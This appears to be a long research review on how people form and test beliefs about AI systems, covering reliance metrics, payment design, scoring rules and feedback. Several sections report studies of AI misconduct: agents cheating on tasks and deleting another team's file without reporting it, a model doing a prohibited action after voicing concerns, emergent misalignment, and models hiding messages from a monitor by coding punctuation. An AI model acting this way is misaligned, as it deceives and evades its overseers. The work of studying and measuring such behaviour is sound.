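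The evidence is too weak to conclude that understanding does harm. The group that saw the long video had fewer native speakers, and when the researchers accounted for this, the differences in how many flawed suggestions people accepted were not statistically significant. A pilot with eight people had found the opposite result. Flawed suggestions made up 11% of the suggestions people accepted after the long video and 22% after the short one.

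Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much. They didn't ask participants to estimate how many suggestions were flawed, so they can't distinguish this from other possible causes, such as participants paying closer attention to content than to spelling. Participants could also accept a suggestion without thinking it was correct. One described accepting a flawed suggestion and then removing the wrong part.

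The long video explained that a language model generates the suggestions and a filter removes some of them. It didn't explain how often the suggestions contain mistakes or how to spot them, so there was little reason to expect it to improve anyone's idea of the error boundary. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* makes a similar point using a word game that people played with an AI partner. It says people need to study a system's behavior as well as its technology to know what the system can do. Players who won more often estimated their partner's abilities better, but the study doesn't show whether good estimates helped them win or winning taught them more about their partner.

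### What a decision leaves out

A worker who thinks Marvin is 81% likely to be right and one who thinks it is 99% likely will both accept its answer, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing the penalty for accepting a wrong answer. If accepting a right answer earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses L cents, accepting is worthwhile when the chance that the answer is right is above L/(L + 4).

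| Penalty for accepting a wrong answer | Accept if the chance of a right answer is above |
|---|---|
| 4 cents | 50% |
| 16 cents | 80% |
| 36 cents | 90% |
| 76 cents | 95% |

Someone who accepts at a penalty of 16 cents but not at 36 appears to hold a belief between 80% and 90%. But the experimenter has to offer her the same kind of object at several penalties to measure this, and her belief may change as she learns from the results.

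These thresholds also assume that she cares only about her average earnings. Suppose she minds losing a cent twice as much as she likes gaining one. At the 16-cent penalty, she should accept only if 4p is greater than 32(1 − p), so her threshold is 89% instead of 80%. If she believes that Marvin is 85% likely to be right, she will press Compute, and a researcher who assumes the 80% threshold will wrongly conclude that she underestimates Marvin. Paying her in chances of a prize avoids this error here too. Accepting could win a fixed prize if Marvin is right, and pressing Compute could give an 80% chance of the same prize.

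Effort is harder to remove, because checking an answer outside the laboratory usually takes longer than the single click it took in the factory game. Someone may also accept an answer out of curiosity, if accepting it is the only way to find out whether the system was right.

In many experiments there is no Compute button, and the alternative to the AI's answer is the person's own. Suppose a right answer earns 5 cents and a wrong one loses 2, whoever it came from. Let p be the chance that the AI is right and s the chance that she is. She should accept the AI's answer when

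5p − 2(1 − p) > 5s − 2(1 − s),

which simplifies to p > s. The payments cancel out, so raising the penalty would make her mistakes more expensive without changing which answer she should choose. Accepting shows only that she thinks the AI is more likely to be right than she is. She might think that the AI has a 95% chance and she has 90%, or that they have 30% and 20%.

### Relying too much, or at the wrong times

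Researchers often say that people rely on an AI too much if they accept its wrong answers, and too little if they reject its right ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that these definitions can lead to contradictions. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, she seems to have relied on it too little. Yet in several experiments, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

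Both can happen at once. Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about 100 patients, and in each case one of them is right. For 50 patients with a disease unfamiliar to the doctor, the AI is right 90% of the time. For the other 50, whose disease the doctor knows well, the AI is right 40% of the time. The doctor follows the AI for 70% of the patients in each group.

| Strategy | Right answers out of 100 |
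|---|---|
| Always follow the doctor | 35 |
| Always follow the AI | 65 |
| Follow the AI only for the unfamiliar disease | 75 |
| What the doctor does | 56 |

The doctor does worse than the AI alone, but she errs more often by accepting its wrong answers (24.5 on average) than by rejecting its right ones (19.5).

Guo and colleagues resolve this by asking how many right answers she could have got while following the AI equally often. If she still followed it for 70 patients but chose them as well as possible, she would get 71 right, four fewer than with the best strategy. She loses those four by following the AI too often, which the researchers call *reliance loss*. Her actual score is 19 below the best strategy, and she loses the other 15 by following the AI for the wrong patients, which they call *discrimination loss*. She would gain far more by learning which disease the AI is good at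 than by being told to trust it less, which would gain her at most four right answers.

To use this method, an experimenter has to record people's own answers before they see the AI's. The method also assumes that people act on what they believe. If the doctor knew which disease the AI was good at but followed the AI's answers at random because she was in a hurry, the method would count the same 15 answers as a failure to tell the patients apart.

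### What the payments reward

To read beliefs from decisions, an experimenter has to know what participants were trying to achieve. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 experiments in which online workers made decisions with an AI's help, and found that payments were often an afterthought. Only 52 of the papers mentioned a bonus. Most gave no reason for the amounts paid, 12 discussed how the payments might have affected the results, and five discussed how the researchers had explained the payments to participants.

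Without a bonus for accuracy, the payments set no threshold. A participant on a flat fee may accept the AI's answers because she believes them or because she wants to finish sooner. Some bonuses are also hard to interpret. One experiment in the review paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% of the questions right. Once participants are sure of passing or can no longer pass, they have no financial reason to think about the remaining questions.

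Kaur and colleagues sensibly recommend paying people for overall accuracy rather than for the behavior that researchers hope to see. They discuss an experiment on planning trips that paid 20 pence for each correct answer. The researchers could have discouraged people from following the AI blindly by paying more for correct answers when it was wrong. But the experiment was meant to measure how far people follow an AI, and this bonus would have changed how far they did. If a correct answer earned 20 pence when the AI was right and 60 pence when it was wrong, someone who knew the payments should reject advice that she thinks is 70% likely to be right. Rejecting it would earn her 18 pence on average (0.3 × 60), while following it would earn her 14 pence (0.7 × 20).

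They also propose that researchers explain the purpose of their payments and how they chose the base pay and bonus, ask participants whether the payments motivated them, and consider how the scheme may have affected the results. This would help readers judge what a decision means, but there is still little evidence on how payments affect participants. One experiment in the review found that rewards changed how much people over-relied on an AI, while another found that higher stakes had no effect on their trust in it.

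### Asking for the belief as well

The simplest way to separate people's beliefs about an AI system from everything else that affects their decisions is to ask for both the belief and the decision. Biswas and colleagues did this in their experiment with grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. People's estimates of the assistant's accuracy were the main predictor of whether they let it answer. The role of self-confidence is less clear. According to the abstract, more self-confident people relied on the assistant less even when they thought it equally accurate, but according to the introduction, self-confidence didn't predict people's decisions after accounting for their beliefs.

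Ellis and Huang also collected both beliefs and decisions, asking people which of two AI agents would better match their choices between lotteries. In 82% of cases, people delegated to an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other. In the remaining 18%, they delegated to the agent that they expected to do worse, so anyone who inferred their beliefs from these decisions would have been wrong about which agent they expected to do better.

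Stated probabilities have the opposite weakness, since people may not act on the numbers they give. An experimenter can test for this by setting in advance the losses from checking and from missing an error. For example, the losses might justify checking a brief only when its chance of containing an error is above 2%. A supervisor who says the system errs in 1% of its briefs but checks every one probably isn't acting on her estimate.

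## Predicting flattery, cheating and other conduct that overseers care about

Besides whether a system will answer correctly, an overseer may want to predict whether it will flatter its users, invent facts or cheat on a task. Flattery has no answer key, so researchers have to choose how to measure it before they can score predictions, and the same person can look accurate by one measure and badly wrong by another. Cheating is easier to define, but some models cheat so rarely that a forecaster can overstate the rate sixfold with almost no effect on their score.

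### Predicting a chatbot's traits from its instructions

Anyone can make a custom chatbot by writing instructions for a general-purpose model, but it is hard to predict how the chatbot will behave. An instruction to be supportive, for example, might produce one that never disagrees. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 Americans to write instructions for a chatbot that would support someone through difficult times. Before talking to the chatbot, each person predicted eight of its traits on scales from 0 to 10, which ran between opposites such as "honest" and "sycophantic" (flattering).

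The researchers didn't score these predictions against what the chatbot went on to say. They scored them against activity inside the model, a small one called Llama-3.2-3B. For empathy, they did this in four steps:

1. The model answered 40 questions, such as how it would support a friend who had lost a job, under instructions to be empathetic and again under instructions to be cold.
2. The researchers averaged the model's activity (the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text) over each set of answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, b, is a direction that stands for empathy.
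3. They took the activity, a, at the end of a participant's instructions and measured how far it points in that direction: s = a·b/‖b‖.
4. They divided s by the strongest score they could get from instructions written to be as extreme as possible, so that scores run from −1 to 1.

They then treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits, for a total of 16. They dropped "toxic" because nobody's instructions produced any toxicity. The table gives the average error for the other 15, in standard deviations.

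| Average error | Traits |
|---|---|
| Overestimated | Encouraging (1.19), casual (1.06), honest (1.06), funny (1.04), factual (0.98), empathetic (0.74), antisocial (0.23) |
| Underestimated | Serious (1.82), sycophantic (0.42), formal (0.35), respectful (0.29) |
| No clear error | Unempathetic, social, hallucinatory, discouraging |

(The paper gives 0.17 for "respectful", but its own test statistic implies 0.29.)

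Karny and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias, since people expected more honesty and encouragement, and less flattery, than they got. However, people also expected slightly less respect than they got, and the largest error concerned seriousness, which is neither good nor bad. The 11 errors also overlap, because "honest" and "sycophantic" are two ends of one scale, so a person who placed her chatbot too close to the honest end could add to both errors.

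Participants' predictions correlated positively with their own chatbots' measured scores for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. The predictions were good at distinguishing chatbots with more of a trait from those with less, but poor at estimating how strong the trait was. The second finding is less certain, because participants chose a number from 0 to 10 without knowing that a score of 1 meant "as empathetic as the most extreme instructions we tried". Short instructions also produced stronger scores than long ones with the same meaning, so a participant who wrote long instructions could seem to have overestimated every trait. Instruction length can't be the whole explanation, because people underestimated seriousness by a wide margin.

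The traits with no clear error also need some caution, because individual errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The measure of hallucination was also the weakest of the eight. To check the measures, the researchers had another model write instructions that called for each trait at five levels, then looked at how closely the scores followed those levels. The levels explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the traits, but only a little over half for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination.

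About half the participants saw a circular chart of their chatbot's scores before they talked to it. They rated the chart's helpfulness at almost 6 out of 7, but they revised their instructions no more often than the others and felt no better able to predict unintended behavior. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.6 against 5.1 out of 7), but their trust hadn't risen significantly more than the other group's, so the chart may not have caused the difference.

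### Does talking to the chatbot help?

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a larger experiment. The researchers paid 246 people $7 each to read a chatbot's instructions, predict how it would rate on six traits from −10 to 10, chat with it for ten minutes and rate it again. The traits were empathy, toxicity, romantic tone, flattery, sophistication and how robotic the chatbot was. One set of instructions described a helpful assistant and the other a bold character willing to play any role. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers again scored people against its internal activity, but this time they updated that measure after every message.

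They rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and computed each person's error as the square root of the average squared difference between rating and measurement across the six traits. They call this calibration error, although it doesn't measure whether probabilities match frequencies.

| No display | Assistant | Role-play character |
|---|---|---|
| Error before chatting | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Error after chatting, against the average score over the conversation | 0.64 | 0.69 |
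| Error after chatting, against the score from the instructions alone | 0.63 | 0.71 |

These errors are large. If the true scores were spread evenly between −1 and 1, someone who marked the middle of every scale would have an error of 0.58. People did no better after reading the chatbot's replies for ten minutes and, if anything, did slightly worse.

Everyone then repeated the task with the other chatbot. A third of the participants again saw no scores, a third saw a chart based only on the instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed with every message, along with a graph of how each trait's score had changed. After the conversation, people with either chart made errors that were 0.36 standard deviations smaller than those of people without one. If errors follow a bell curve, the average person with a chart did better than about 64% of those without one. People with the changing chart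 did better than people with the fixed one by a similar amount. Most of the benefit came with the role-play character, whose scores changed more.

The charts may also have kept people from becoming overconfident. Those who never saw one rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end than at the start, though their predictions hadn't improved. There was no such rise in the ratings of those who saw a chart.

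It is less clear that the charts taught people anything about the chatbot, because they displayed the numbers that the researchers used as the right answers. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, which takes more than reading a number off a chart. But someone who watched the empathy score stay negative for nine messages could rate empathy as negative without knowing why it was negative. A stronger test would ask people about a new conversation without showing them the chart.

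### Is activity inside a model a fair standard?

One participant asked the role-play character for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. The participant ignored the chart and read the replies, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative after every message and averaged −0.38, so the participant's error was one of the larger ones in the group. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies did read as supportive.

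The researchers argue for trusting the model's internal activity because a model might put agreeing with the user ahead of the facts without showing any sign of it in its reply. They also cite earlier research in which directions like these in the activity influenced what a model does. Their scores passed a stricter check than in 2025. When they wrote instructions calling for a trait at ten different levels, the level explained at least 90% of the variation in scores for each of the six traits.

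That check shows that the scores follow the instructions, but not that they follow the model's conduct. Three people also checked the method by hand, but they rated the instructions, not the replies. The researchers took each score at the end of the user's message, before the model started its reply, so the score may partly reflect the topic. When one participant asked whether to put the maximum into a retirement account, a topic that calls for little empathy, the empathy score dropped from slightly positive to −0.65.

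Flattery is the clearest example of this difficulty. In simulated conversations with the assistant, messages designed to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages designed to draw out flattery raised the flattery score by only 0.06. Either the assistant flattered little more than usual or the score barely detects flattery, and we would have to read the replies to know which.

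A count of cases is a better standard for an overseer. Researchers could count how often the chatbot gives in to users who insist on something false, as Blandfort and Pawar did for other models, and ask people to predict the number. They could then make their own prediction from the chatbot's internal activity and compare the two. If they could predict more of the lapses from internal activity than a careful reader could from the text, that would be a good reason to show the activity to users.

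### What experts expected

Ordinary users' mistakes may be unsurprising, since they know little about how models work, but there is some evidence that experts also failed to foresee an important kind of misconduct. Researchers trained models on a narrow kind of bad data, such as computer code with security holes, and the models began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. This result is known as *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, lists examples of the misbehavior, including sexism, encouraging users to harm themselves, and stating that AI should enslave humans. The effect was especially strong in GPT-4o.

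Before publishing, the researchers asked other people to predict what would happen. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that they ran "a little survey" without revealing that they had a surprising result, and that people didn't expect it. The follow-up study describes the respondents as experts who found the result "highly unexpected".

These remarks do not include how many people answered, how the researchers chose them, what the questions were or whether anyone gave a probability. Without those details, readers cannot score the experts' predictions or tell whether the experts had thought the result unlikely or had never considered it.

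Asking before publication was sensible, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. But a single surprise is weak evidence that experts forecast badly. Suppose they consider 20 possible results and correctly give each a 10% chance. There is an 88% chance that at least one will happen, and researchers will publish and ask about that one. A fair test would fix the list of experiments in advance, collect a probability for each, and score all the forecasts, including those for results that did not occur.

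The abstract of a later journal paper on emergent misalignment, listed among the Center on Long-Term Risk's research, calls for "a mature science of alignment" that can predict when training will cause misbehavior. Scored forecasts of this kind would be one way to measure progress toward that.

### When misconduct is rare

Cheating is easier to count than flattery. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the test measures the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting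 it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Someone who assumes all AI systems behave alike and predicts the same rate for both will be wrong by at least 31 percentage points for at least one of them.

Even the true rate for the better model is uncertain. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had one variant, there were 125 runs, and 0.8% is one run. The real number of runs was probably different, since 62.8% of 125 is 78.5, which isn't a whole number. One case in 125 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 4.4%, so a forecaster who said 3% might be closer to the true rate than the published figure is.

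The count also depends on who or what decides whether a run involved cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read each run of its cybersecurity tests and flag any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. AISI warns that this monitor may miss cases, so the measured cheating rates are lower bounds. Even so, AISI caught every tested model trying to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

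False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest runs. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, the monitor will flag about 1.1% of all runs, and over four in ten of those will be honest. If the model cheats in 60% of runs, hardly any flagged runs will be honest. Someone therefore has to read the flagged runs before scoring forecasts of a rare kind of misconduct.

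Reading only part of a run can also mislead. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a prohibited action and then carry it out anyway. A supervisor who stopped reading after the concerns would have wrongly predicted that the model would not take the action.

### The setting of a forecast

Researchers can get more cases by creating situations that invite the behavior. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) presents a system that does this with games. In one game, a model has to pass information to a partner while a monitor penalizes it for doing so openly. The only messages it may send are "Received." and "Received!", so it can cheat by using the punctuation as a code. Five models played 204 scenarios three times each.

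| Behavior | Share of games with an attempt | Scenarios with at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 54.8% | 25 of 31 |
| Betrayal | 49.7% | 31 of 38 |
| Sabotage | 43.1% | 24 of 33 |
| Exploiting a loophole | 30.3% | 20 of 28 |
| Covert coordination | 13.3% | 8 of 24 |

Predictions of rates this high are much easier to score, but the researchers chose games in which misconduct is useful and told the models to play to win, so 55% is not a rate of deception to expect in office work. The rates also include failed attempts. Gu and colleagues record separately whether a model carried the behavior through and whether it worked. A forecaster thinking of successful sabotage would give a lower number than one thinking of attempts.

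Models made no attempt at covert coordination in two-thirds of the scenarios tested, so how often they coordinate in secret depends mostly on the setting. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) predicts in its headline that cheating on small tasks is a warning about serious ones. That may be right, but a model could also be more careful when more is at stake, or think that it is being tested. Measuring the same models on both low-stakes and high-stakes tasks would test the prediction.

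### Choosing a score for rare conduct

Suppose a model cheats in 0.8% of runs. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 5% instead of 0.8% raises her expected penalty by only (0.05 − 0.008)², or about 0.0018.

A forecaster who says 0% gets an even smaller extra penalty than one who says 5%, because 0 is closer to 0.008 than 0.05 is. Her extra penalty is 0.000064, about 28 times smaller. Yet her mistake may do more harm. If a check takes ten minutes and undetected cheating wastes 2,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile when the chance of cheating is above 0.5%. The forecaster who says 5% correctly checks every run. The one who says 0% never checks and loses an average of 16 minutes per run, six more than the checks would have taken.

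The logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, treats 0% as worse than 5%. With a true rate of p and a report of q, the extra expected penalty is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

| Stated probability of cheating | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.028 |
| 2% | 0.00014 | 0.0047 |
| 0.1% | 0.00005 | 0.0097 |
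| 0.01% | 0.00006 | 0.027 |
| 0% | 0.00006 | Infinite |

The two columns use different scales, so scores should be compared only within a column. The Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0%. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 0.01% is about as bad as one of 5%, and a forecast of 0% is the worst because it risks an infinite penalty. Experimenters can limit the largest penalty to 6.9 by refusing forecasts below, say, 0.1%.

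The logarithmic rule penalizes a forecast of 0% only if cheating occurs during the test. If the true rate is 0.8%, there is a 37% chance that 125 runs will include no cheating, and the forecast then gets a perfect score under either rule. The chance of seeing at least one case in n runs is 1 − 0.992ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 373 runs.

Another option is to ask how many times the model will cheat in 1,000 runs. The true rate gives about eight cases, while the forecasters who said 5% and 0% would answer 50 and none. A large count reduces the effect of luck, but squaring the errors, as the Brier score does, still penalizes 50 far more than none, since 42² is 1,764 and 8² is 64. With the logarithmic rule, scoring the count ranks forecasters exactly as adding up the scores from 1,000 separate runs would. Compared with forecasting the true rate, the extra penalty is about 28 for a forecast of 5% and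 10 for a forecast of 0.1%.

Asking for ranges might suit overseers better. A forecaster could divide 100% among "less than 1 in 1,000", "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100", "1 in 100 to 1 in 10" and "more than 1 in 10". This measures whether she has the right order of magnitude, and the experimenter can place the boundaries at the rates at which people should start checking. When the true rate is near a boundary, the measured rate can still fall in the wrong range by chance. If the true rate is 0.8%, 1,000 runs have about an 18% chance of showing a rate above 1%, while 10,000 runs have about a 1% chance.

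### What raters believe they are rating

People's beliefs about an AI system also affect what the system learns. Developers train many models on human ratings, which makes highly rated behavior more common. Lang and Forré (2025) argue in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a rating reflects what the rater *believes* the system did, so developers who want to learn the rater's values need to model her beliefs.

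In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it, and the raters approved. If training rewards whatever the raters approve, the robot learns to put its hand in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the raters believed the hand was holding the ball could conclude that they value grasping, and reward that instead.

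In Lang and Forré's theory, each output has a set of features. Let λ be how strongly each feature is present, ε how strongly the rater believes it is present, and R how much she values it. Then

- the output's true worth to her is the sum of λ × R over all the features,
- her rating is the sum of ε × R.

A developer who knows ε can work out R from the ratings, and then use λ to calculate what each output is really worth to her. One of their examples is computer code with a security hole that the rater misses. Here is a simpler version with made-up numbers.

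| Program | What it is | What the rater believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 3 |
| B | Works, with a security hole | Works | 3 |
| C | Works, with a security hole | Works, with a security hole | −2 |

Suppose the developer has ratings only for A and B. If he assumes that the rater notices everything, he will conclude that she doesn't mind security holes, and the model he trains won't learn to avoid them. If he knows that she missed the one in B, he will see that these ratings don't show whether she likes or dislikes security holes. Once he also has her rating of C, where she noticed the hole and took off five points, he can work out that B is worth −2 to her, although she gave it a 3.

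Lang and Forré prove that even if the rater misses some holes, the developer can recover her values as long as the features she believes she has seen, across all the outputs she rates, can be combined to reproduce every mix of features that actually occurs. They call a belief model with this property complete.

The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the developer knows what the rater believes about every output. Lang and Forré relax this assumption by showing that the developer can use a broader model of the rater's beliefs, as long as it is complete and can represent the true one. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models but haven't tested this.

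Ratings alone don't show what the rater believed. If she had noticed the hole in B and thought it harmless in such a small program, she would also have given it a 3, and a developer who assumed that she missed it would draw the wrong conclusion. He could instead ask her how likely each program is to contain a security hole, and pay her for accuracy on programs where he has planted some. Her answers would show him how well she spots security holes and how to interpret her ratings. Since he decides how many holes to plant, he also wouldn't have to wait for rare ones to occur on their own.

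## Does feedback make the beliefs accurate?

People who see how an AI system performs usually correct their estimate of its overall success rate within a few dozen tasks. Learning which tasks it will get wrong is much harder. How much their predictions improve depends largely on the kind of information they receive. Outcome feedback shows whether the system got a task right. Feedback on a person's own judgment shows how accurate or well calibrated their predictions have been. Instruction describes the system, for example by stating its error rate.

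### Sixty rounds of delegation

A firm that gives an AI system part of its work sees how the system does on that part and nothing else. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, put 117 people in this position. The tasks were school mathematics questions, and the AI's results were GPT-3.5's recorded answers. Blue questions were at grade-school level and green ones at high-school level. The researchers chose them to give these success rates:

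| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for humans) | 78% | 66% |
| Green (hard for humans) | 23% | 66% |

Participants had to discover that the best policy was to give the blue questions to humans and the green ones to the AI. In each of 60 rounds they saw a question, gave it to the AI or to a random human, and learned only whether their pick had solved it. They earned 3 cents for each success. At the end they decided who should solve ten more questions of each color, with up to $2 at stake.

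For about half the participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others, the instructions described it as a "black box" and avoided comparing it to a person. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the second presentation to weaken projection, so that fewer people would delegate everything to the AI.

| Final decision | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
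|---|---|---|
| AI for both colors (over-adoption) | 34% | 15% |
| AI for green, humans for blue (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only barely (p = 0.046). The groups were small, and the first difference was between about 20 people and nine. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box but no increase in best choices, so the finding on over-adoption has better support than the finding on best choices. The researchers reran the experiment and told participants the school levels because many people in the earlier sample had misjudged which color humans found harder.

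The black-box presentation also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which could reduce over-adoption by itself. But the difference was still about 20 percentage points when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for initial beliefs.

### How a wrong belief survives

Suppose Fiona knows the human success rates and projects fully, meaning she judges the AI as she would a person with a single level of ability. The numbers below come from the test designers' formula, leaving out guessing.

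1. Fiona gives the AI only green questions. It solves 66% of them, while humans solve 23%, so she concludes that it is far more able than a human.
2. A person that able would do even better on easy questions. Fiona expects the AI to solve 96% of the blue ones, compared with 78% for humans, so she hands those over too.
3. The AI solves only 66% of the blue questions. Fiona lowers her estimate of its ability until it fits all the results as well as a single number can. She now expects 90% on blue and 42% on green.
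4. Both figures are above the human ones, so she keeps using the AI for everything.

Fiona's two estimates average 66%, which is the overall success rate she sees. She would have to count the blue and green results separately to notice that she is wrong about both.

Suppose the AI could solve only 30% of the blue questions. Its overall rate would be 48%, slightly below the human average of 50.5%. Fiona would decide it was slightly less able than a human and take back all the questions, including the green ones, on which it was almost three times as successful. She would then see no more of its results, so she would have no new evidence to change her mind.

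Bad luck can have the same effect on someone with no theory about AI. An AI that succeeds 66% of the time will fail its first two tasks about 12% of the time. Someone who gives up then will keep her low opinion of the AI, while someone who sees two early successes will probably keep using it and correct her high opinion as she sees later failures.

### What the participants learned

Dreyfuss and Raux also asked participants to estimate success rates at the start, middle and end of the 60 rounds, and paid them 5 cents for each accurate estimate.

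| | Truth | "Morgan": start | "Morgan": end | "Black box": start | "Black box": end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on blue | 66% | 89% | 71% | 75% | 61% |
| AI on green | 66% | 79% | 70% | 63% | 65% |
| Humans on blue | 78% | 75% | 72% | 74% | 69% |
| Humans on green | 23% | 53% | 48% | 49% | 42% |

Average beliefs about the AI ended within about five points of the truth, and most of the improvement came in the first 30 rounds. At first, people expected Morgan to do better on blue questions, but by the end they gave it almost the same chance on both colors. These averages are far from Fiona's 90% and 42%.

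Some people may still have projected. In the earlier, larger sample, participants who rated Morgan 10 points higher than others did on blue questions also rated it 4.5 points higher on green ones at the start. This difference shrank with experience, to 2.6 points by the end. For the black box, it shrank from 1.5 points to 0.7.

Participants' largest error at the end was thinking that humans solved over 40% of the green questions, when the actual figure was 23%. They had given more than 20 of the 30 green questions to the AI, so they had seen humans attempt only seven to nine and solve about two. The mistake did little harm here, because participants still thought the AI was better. But if the AI had solved 35% of the green questions, someone who believed that humans solved 48% would have wrongly reassigned them to humans.

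Small errors mattered more on the blue questions. Humans were 12 points better than the AI, but participants in the Morgan group ended up thinking that humans were only one point better. Their beliefs about humans and about the AI were each off by only five or six points, but in opposite directions, and errors like these can lead people to choose the wrong option.

Some people would over-adopt the AI even if no one held a false theory about it. Suppose a person gives 15 blue questions to humans and 15 to the AI, and judges only by the results. Humans will solve 11.7 on average and the AI 10, but the AI will do at least as well as the humans more than a quarter of the time. If the person tosses a coin after a tie, they will give the blue questions to the AI about a fifth of the time. Luck alone could account for the 15% in the black-box group.

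Outcome feedback seems to have improved calibration in this experiment, at least on average. Everyone received feedback, so there is no comparison group for measuring how much beliefs would have changed without it. The experiment also couldn't test whether people got better at telling the AI's good tasks from its bad ones, because the AI did equally well on both colors.

### Seeing every result

People might learn more if they saw the AI's results whether or not they had used it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the participants then saw both actual scores. The AI systems were language models available by January 2023,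 and the researchers matched them to the human partners in each subject.

Without feedback, people rated AI partners 3.0 points above themselves and human partners 0.8 points above. People who received feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Feedback corrected most of their mistake about the AI's general level, but at the end they still rated the stronger AI partners about 0.6 points out of 12 above equally strong humans.

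Participants also expected an AI's performance to vary less between subjects than a person's. Because of the matching, the AI partners' strengths were about as uneven as the humans'. A partner's strengths in each subject are harder to learn from this kind of feedback than their overall level, because participants saw 16 scores in total but only four for each subject.

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, tested whether people can learn to predict an image classifier's individual errors. They showed 149 people 60 photographs, mostly of sports, and asked whether the classifier would label each one as baseball. After every prediction, participants saw the classifier's answer. In the second and third blocks of 20, half the participants also saw the four photographs closest to the one in question by the classifier's own measurements.

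| Correct predictions out of 20 | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Outcome feedback and similar photographs | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier labeled exactly 14 correctly in every block. Anyone who always predicted a correct label would have scored 14. The average score of people who received only outcome feedback never reached 14, so their ideas about when the classifier would fail lowered their scores overall. One participant wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people also failed to improve over repeated trials.

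The similar photographs helped, although 14.3 is barely better than always predicting a correct label. They also made participants worse at telling for themselves whether a photograph showed baseball, with accuracy falling from 99% beforehand to 92% in the next block. Some participants seem to have started classifying the photographs as the classifier did. A supervisor who learned to predict a system in this way might become worse at noticing its mistakes.

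Outcome feedback worked better in the factory game than with the classifier, probably because workers could see the features that the AI's errors depended on, while the classifier's errors depended on thousands of hidden measurements. Outcome feedback can improve discrimination, but only if people can find a pattern in the outcomes.

### Reading streaks

People may also see patterns that aren't there. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people 24 records, each listing eight outcomes as successes or failures. Everyone saw the same records, but some participants thought they came from ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot predicting stock prices, some from human forecasters and some from dice. After each record, participants decided whether to "count on" the next outcome being a success.

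A source's past success rate affected people's decisions most when they thought the source was human, less when they thought it was an AI, and least when they thought it was dice. It makes sense for the record to matter least for dice, because eight rolls of fair dice don't help us predict the next one. If we know nothing about a forecaster's ability and consider every success rate equally likely, six successes out of eight should lead us to expect a 70% chance of another, and two out of eight a 30% chance. It is less clear why the same record should count for less when it belongs to an AI than to a person.

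To study streaks, Herold and colleagues compared records such as success-failure-success-failure followed by four successes with the same record in reverse. Both contain six successes, so the order shouldn't matter if the chance of success is constant. With dice, people strongly expected a streak to end. They reacted to streaks by AI forecasters much as they did to streaks by human ones. The researchers describe people's view of AI as "quasi-human".

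A supervisor who reads streaks in this way may treat an AI's last few results as a sign of how well it is currently able to perform. That would be reasonable when judging a person, who can get tired or lose confidence. A fixed model doesn't change in these ways, though its results can still cluster if similar tasks arrive together.

### Advice and instruction
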